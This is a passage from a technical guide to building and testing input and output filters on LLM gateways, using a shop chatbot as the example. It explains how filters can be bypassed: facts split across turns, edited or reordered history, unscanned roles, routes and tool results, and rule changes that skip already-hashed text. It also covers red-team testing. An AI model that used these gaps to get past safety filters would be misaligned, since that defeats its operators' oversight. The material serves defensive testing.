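This is called a hash chain. The gateway needs to store only the last value. When the next request arrives, the gateway recalculates the chain over the earlier messages and compares the result with the stored value. If a client has edited, moved, relabelled or deleted any of those messages, the last value will almost certainly differ. The gateway could hand the value to the application instead of storing it, but it would then need to include a secret key in the calculation. Otherwise, the client could change the history and calculate a matching value.

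A mismatch doesn't always mean an attack, because customers also split conversations into branches when they edit old questions or ask for a new answer. *VCT* (2026) describes a record that gives each branch its own hash chain and covers all the branches of a conversation with a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. The system is meant to protect users from a dishonest server, but a gateway could use a similar structure to check its clients. A simpler gateway could treat any history that doesn't match as new text and filter all of it. It would have to do the same when a long conversation arrives as a first request, because it would have no earlier record of that conversation.

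The record should never contain a message that the filter blocked. Strands Agents replaces such messages with "User input redacted" by default, according to its *BedrockGuardrailRedactionConfig*. Pydantic prefers to rewrite text that contains a password or access key, because blocking would lose useful work and still leave the key in the history. The shop should therefore save the masked version of m₆, so that no later request contains the phone number.

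### How LiteLLM scans only new text

A gateway doesn't have to filter the same message twice. LiteLLM's `only_scan_new_messages` setting for Bedrock filters is based on this idea. It is off by default and works only with filters that block, because a masking filter has to mask the old text again on every request.

The client gives each conversation a session ID and sends it with every request. On the first request, LiteLLM sends all the text it has selected for scanning to the filter. If the filter passes the text, LiteLLM stores a SHA-256 hash of each piece under the filter's name and the session ID. On the next request, it calculates the hashes again, skips any piece whose hash is already stored and sends only the rest to the filter. The main model still receives the whole conversation.

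The three-turn conversation about Harlow Timber, the shop's former oak supplier, shows what this catches and what it misses. The customer's questions are u₁, u₂ and u₃, and the assistant's first two answers are a₁ and a₂. The supplier's name is in a₁, and u₃ is "How much are you asking them to pay back?" The table leaves out the system prompt.

| Request | Text in the request | Text the filter reads |
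|---|---|---|
| First | u₁ | u₁ |
| Second | u₁, a₁, u₂ | a₁, u₂ |
| Third | u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃ | a₂, u₃ |
| Third, after the client adds a phone number to u₁ | u₁ (edited), a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃ | u₁ (edited), a₂, u₃ |

In the last row, the edited question has a new hash, so the filter reads it and finds the phone number. A filter that reads only the newest user message, u₃, would have let the number through.

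In the third row, the filter makes a mistake even though nobody has changed anything. It scans a statement that the new oak is slightly lighter, then a question about what "they" have to pay back. The supplier's name is in a₁, which the filter scanned one request earlier and doesn't scan again. Each piece is harmless alone, and no hash can show that u₃ gives a₁ a new meaning. LiteLLM therefore recommends a full scan for any policy that has to judge new text together with old. Giovanny and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their tests, in which false claims went undetected when they were split across harmless-looking pieces.

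The shop can use both methods. A filter for phone numbers can read only new text, and a guard model can read the whole conversation to enforce the rule about the lawsuit. The saving from the first is large. With n customer messages of L tokens each, a system prompt of S tokens and answers of A tokens, reading each piece once takes:

S + L × n + A × (n − 1)

For the earlier 20-message example, this comes to 10,700 tokens, compared with 119,000 for rereading the whole conversation on every turn and 4,000 for reading only the newest customer message. The filter still reads every word at least once, using less than a tenth of the tokens that full rereading takes.

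LiteLLM does a full scan when it can't determine which text it has already scanned. This happens when a request has no session ID or when the stored hashes have expired, by default after 24 hours. It can also happen when the gateway runs as several copies that don't share memory, because a request may reach a copy that has never handled the conversation. A full scan is slower and more expensive, but it doesn't skip any text.

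lumen-argus' *Dedup Layers* describes a similar design in a proxy that searches requests for secrets such as access keys. The proxy doesn't store the hashes of a blocked request until it has removed the offending text. If it stored them at once, the client could send the same text again and the filter would skip it. Its hashes cover the text of each message but not the role or position, so a client could rearrange messages that have already passed. That doesn't matter for a phone number, but it could for a rule about who agreed to what.

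A filter that skips messages it has already scanned can leave old text unchecked when its rules change, as can a filter that reads only the last message. In an example from lumen-argus, a customer's first message contains an access key, and the filter only raises an alert. The proxy stores the message's hash and skips the message in the next request. If the operator had changed the alert to a block between the two requests, the key would still have gone through until the hash expired or the operator cleared the memory. LiteLLM stores hashes under the filter's name, so renaming the filter whenever its rules change should force a new scan.

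### When the filter misses an attack

A filter on the main model's answers can catch attacks that the input filter missed. In the earlier example, 0.5% of attacks on the shop got past the input filter and made the model discuss the lawsuit. If an answer filter misses a fifth of those forbidden answers, the success rate falls to 0.1%. That miss rate has to be measured on answers to attacks that passed the input filter, because both filters may fail on the same kind of text.

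Some rules are also easier to enforce on answers than on requests. Customers can ask about Harlow Timber's debt in many ways, but a damaging answer has to say something about the debt. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a filter that checks requests and answers separately. If an answer breaks a rule, the system can ask the model to correct it, check the new version and send that to the user. A customer with a harmless question would then get a useful reply instead of a refusal.

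An answer filter runs too late to keep a phone number from the provider. It also can't stop a tool call that the application has already carried out. The company therefore needs to limit what the model can reveal and do if every filter fails.

The most reliable way to keep a fact out of the answers is to keep it from the model. The shop's system prompt has to tell the assistant not to discuss the lawsuit, but it can omit the amount the shop is claiming. If that figure is in neither the prompt nor any database the assistant can search, a customer who gets past the filters can get only a guess. Similarly, a stock lookup should return the waiting time for a table but not the name and phone number of the last person who ordered one.

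To limit what a model can do, security engineers use the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the powers it needs for its task. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) recommends tying the tools a model may use to the identity of the user, even for an ordinary company chatbot. The shop's refund tool could take the customer's identity from the website's login rather than from the model. The tool would then reach only that customer's orders, whatever the model writes. It could also send refunds only to the card that paid for the order. That would stop the thief in the earlier example, whose request for a refund to a new account looked exactly like an honest one.

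A gateway can enforce some of these limits itself. TrueFoundry can check a tool call's arguments and the caller's permissions before the tool runs, and block the call if that check fails. It can also check the tool's result before the model receives it. However, a control can judge only the actions that pass through it (Toyoda, Leung and U, *guardscope*, 2026). The shop should therefore put its refund limits in the payment service, which must process every refund, including those requested outside the gateway.

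Limiting the refund amount can make an attack unprofitable. In the earlier example, closing accounts after ten blocks raised the average cost of a successful attack to $20. If the shop allows one automatic refund of up to $15 per order and sends larger refunds to an employee, the average attacker loses money. Attackers may still profit if they share a method that works.

### Testing with a marker word

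An operator can test which parts of a request a filter checks by banning a harmless word that doesn't occur in normal traffic, such as "marzipan" for a furniture shop. The operator then sends a series of requests, each with the word in a different place. If the gateway forwards one of them, the filter hasn't checked that place. A pattern list is best for this test because it matches the literal word without having to interpret it.

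The number of messages in a test matters because a filter may read the wrong one. Kong's pattern filter, released in February 2024, read the first user message instead of the last, a fault Kong fixed that September. The table compares three sets of results for a filter set to ignore earlier messages. These results follow from Kong's description of the fault and from the rule about inspecting what the gateway forwards.

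| Test request | What the rule requires | What the setting should do | What the faulty version would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user message, with the marker | Block | Block | Block |
| Two user messages, marker in the first | Block | Pass | Block |
| Two user messages, marker in the last | Block | Pass only if the marker is absent, so block | Pass |
| Three user messages, marker in the second | Block | Pass | Pass |

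Only the second and third requests would have revealed the fault. The table also distinguishes a software fault from a setting that works as described but inspects too little, and an operator needs to know about both.

A full test covers every role, position and field, the places where filters described earlier would have missed the word. Five roles in three positions make 15 requests, and eight further fields bring the total to 23. A gateway with three routes to the model needs 69 requests, which a script can send in a few minutes.

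| Where to put the marker | Possible cause if the request passes |
|---|---|
| An earlier user message | The filter reads only the newest message |
| A user message followed by a system message or tool result | The filter looks only at the end of the list |
| A system or assistant message from the client | The filter trusts the role label |
| A tool result | The filter skips tool messages |
| A tool's description or arguments | The filter reads only the message list |
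| The second of two parts in one message | The filter reads only one part |
| The end of a very long message | The filter cuts the text off |
| A file or its title | The filter can't read attachments |
| A normal message sent by another route or model name | The filter isn't attached to that route |

It is easy to forget that a gateway's filters may not cover every route. agentgateway, for example, runs its filters on chat routes but not on embedding or passthrough routes.

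The test should also include a request with no user messages, to show how the operator's own version handles it. CodSpeed's *fix(guardrails)*, a 2026 entry on a site that measures how code changes affect speed, lists a proposed change to LiteLLM for this case. When set to check only the newest user message, LiteLLM would skip the input check if the request had none.

A status code alone can be misleading. Apache APISIX includes marker tests in its automated test suite, with "badword" as the banned word. In one test, the filter has both an allow pattern and a deny pattern. A message with only the banned word gets an HTTP 400, but the error is for not matching the allow pattern. The same request would get a 400 if the deny pattern were broken, so another test uses the deny pattern alone. An operator should check the reason for each block and also send a request without the marker, which ought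 to pass. The APISIX suite places the word only in system and user messages, so an operator who uses tools would have to add tests for those.

Replacing the provider with a test server that records everything it receives lets the operator compare the inspected text directly with the forwarded text. This is the only good way to test masking, because a request goes through whether the gateway masked it or missed it. Similarly, AWS explains that masked and blocked answers from Bedrock carry the same stop code, so the operator can tell them apart only from the trace.

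Some filters silently do nothing in certain setups. On agentgateway, a filter set to mask streamed answers lets the matching text through unchanged, with no error and no entry in the log. The operator has to set it to reject instead. LiteLLM can attach Bedrock's grounding check, but by default it sends the answer without any reference text, so the check never blocks anything. An operator who tests only whether harmless requests pass won't find either problem.

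The marker test shows what text a filter receives but not whether it receives the messages together. To test that, the operator can tell a guard model to block any conversation that mentions both marzipan and teapots, then put one word in the first user message and the other in the last. If the request passes but the guard model blocks both words in a single message, the gateway is probably sending the messages to the guard model separately. The guard model may instead have trouble with long conversations, so the first attempt should use a short one.

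Operators should repeat the test after every upgrade, even a small one. LiteLLM's patch release 1.89.3, for example, changed how the gateway runs the filters attached to individual models.

### What Amazon's coverage count shows

An operator can turn the character count in Bedrock's trace into a percentage. For AWS's example of 39 characters out of 72:

coverage = 39 / 72 ≈ 54%

The developer apparently left the rest unmarked on purpose, so this figure doesn't indicate a fault, though it would on a gateway that is supposed to check everything.

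The count is most useful as a warning. Suppose the shop's gateway normally reports a coverage of 100%, then drops to 8%. A developer may have put a guardContent block around a product review, which makes the filter skip the customer's own words. The marker test would also find this, but only when somebody ran it, whereas the gateway can record the count on every request.

A high figure is less informative, because the count doesn't show which characters the filter missed. In a message list of 2,400 characters, a filter could skip a 12-character phone number and still report 99.5%. The total may also exclude text that the filter never evaluates, such as tool results and tool definitions. In that case, a request could show 100% despite an injection in m₄ that the filter never evaluated. An operator can find out by adding a 1,000-character tool result to a test request and checking whether the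 total goes up.

The count also doesn't show whether the filter classified the text correctly, but it helps separate the two kinds of failure. If a forbidden request got through with full coverage, the filter probably scanned it but misclassified it, and the operator should check the threshold or the guard model instead of the settings.

AWS's documentation contradicts itself about whether the filter evaluates system prompts. It lists them among the evaluated fields, but a later passage says that the filter ignores a system prompt unless the developer has marked it. An operator could settle this by putting the banned marker word in an unmarked system prompt, then checking the count and whether the filter catches the word.

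When Bedrock masks a phone number, the trace still contains the original, and AWS advises developers to treat the trace as sensitive. An operator who wants only the coverage count should save the two figures in that count and discard the rest of the trace.

### Tests before release

The marker test has definite right answers, so a company can run it automatically and stop a release if any result is wrong. Tests of judgement are harder, because no useful filter gets everything right. These tests need collections of both attacks and harmless conversations, and the company has to decide in advance how many missed attacks and how many wrongly flagged conversations it will accept.

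Software such as garak, an open-source scanner that Nvidia supports, can do much of this work. Its probes send known types of attack, a connector called a generator links it to the system under test, and detectors check each reply for signs that the attack worked. An operator can connect it to the gateway instead of directly to the model, so that each attack has to get past the filter and then the model. The detectors make mistakes, so somebody should read a sample of the replies. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* advises companies to start building a collection of attacks early and to test against it regularly. Any attack that succeeds in real use should be added to that collection. Tests with a fixed collection still give little evidence of how well the gateway would resist an attacker who adapts.

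Harmless test conversations deserve as much care as attacks. In the tests by Giovanny and colleagues, older pattern-based defences flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions. Defences that checked where a text came from flagged none, although reworded instructions could still get past them. Testing only with attacks would not have revealed this difference in false blocks.

The number of harmless conversations limits what a test can prove. If none of n conversations causes a false block, the true rate could still be as high as p, where:

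(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, p is about 3/n, and the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. A clean result on 300 conversations therefore rules out rates above about 1%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations. The test conversations should resemble the shop's own traffic, including long ones and ones where a customer mentions a lawsuit of their own.

### Trial runs without blocking

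After these tests, the company can run the filter on real traffic with blocking turned off. In this mode, agentgateway counts each check under "Audit" if the filter found a match and "Allow" if it didn't. TrueFoundry lets a client add a filter to a single request through a header. The normal filters still run, so developers can try a new filter on chosen requests without weakening the existing protection.

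Suppose the shop's trial covers 10,000 conversations and the filter flags 40. Employees read those 40 and find that 4 broke the rules and 36 were harmless. The filter would have wrongly blocked 0.36% of conversations, and nine out of ten of its blocks would have been mistakes. The shop can look for what the 36 have in common and adjust the filter.

The trial provides much less information about missed violations, because nobody has read the other 9,960 conversations. If employees read a random 300 of them and find no violations, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 1%, so the filter could still have missed about 100 violations. A tester can better measure what the filter misses by planting attacks.

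The shop should count conversations rather than log entries, because a filter that reads the full history logs the same harmless remark again on every later turn.

A trial can still affect customers, because agentgateway refuses a request by default when an outside filter service fails, even if the filter is set only to log. To prevent this, the operator has to set the filter to fail open during the trial, so that requests go through when the service fails. This does no harm, because a filter that only logs wouldn't have blocked them.

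The log may also leak. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that some custom filters had caused the gateway to record full request headers, including API keys in plain text. Administrators could read them in the spending records, and so could anyone with access to the company's monitoring system. LiteLLM has fixed the fault. A trial log may also contain every phone number the filter found, so the shop should mask the numbers before storing the log and delete it when the trial ends.

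The shop can start blocking with one rule before the other. The phone number filter will probably be ready first, since its mistakes are easy to find and correct. The guard model for the lawsuit rule can stay in the trial until employees have read enough of its verdicts to choose a threshold.
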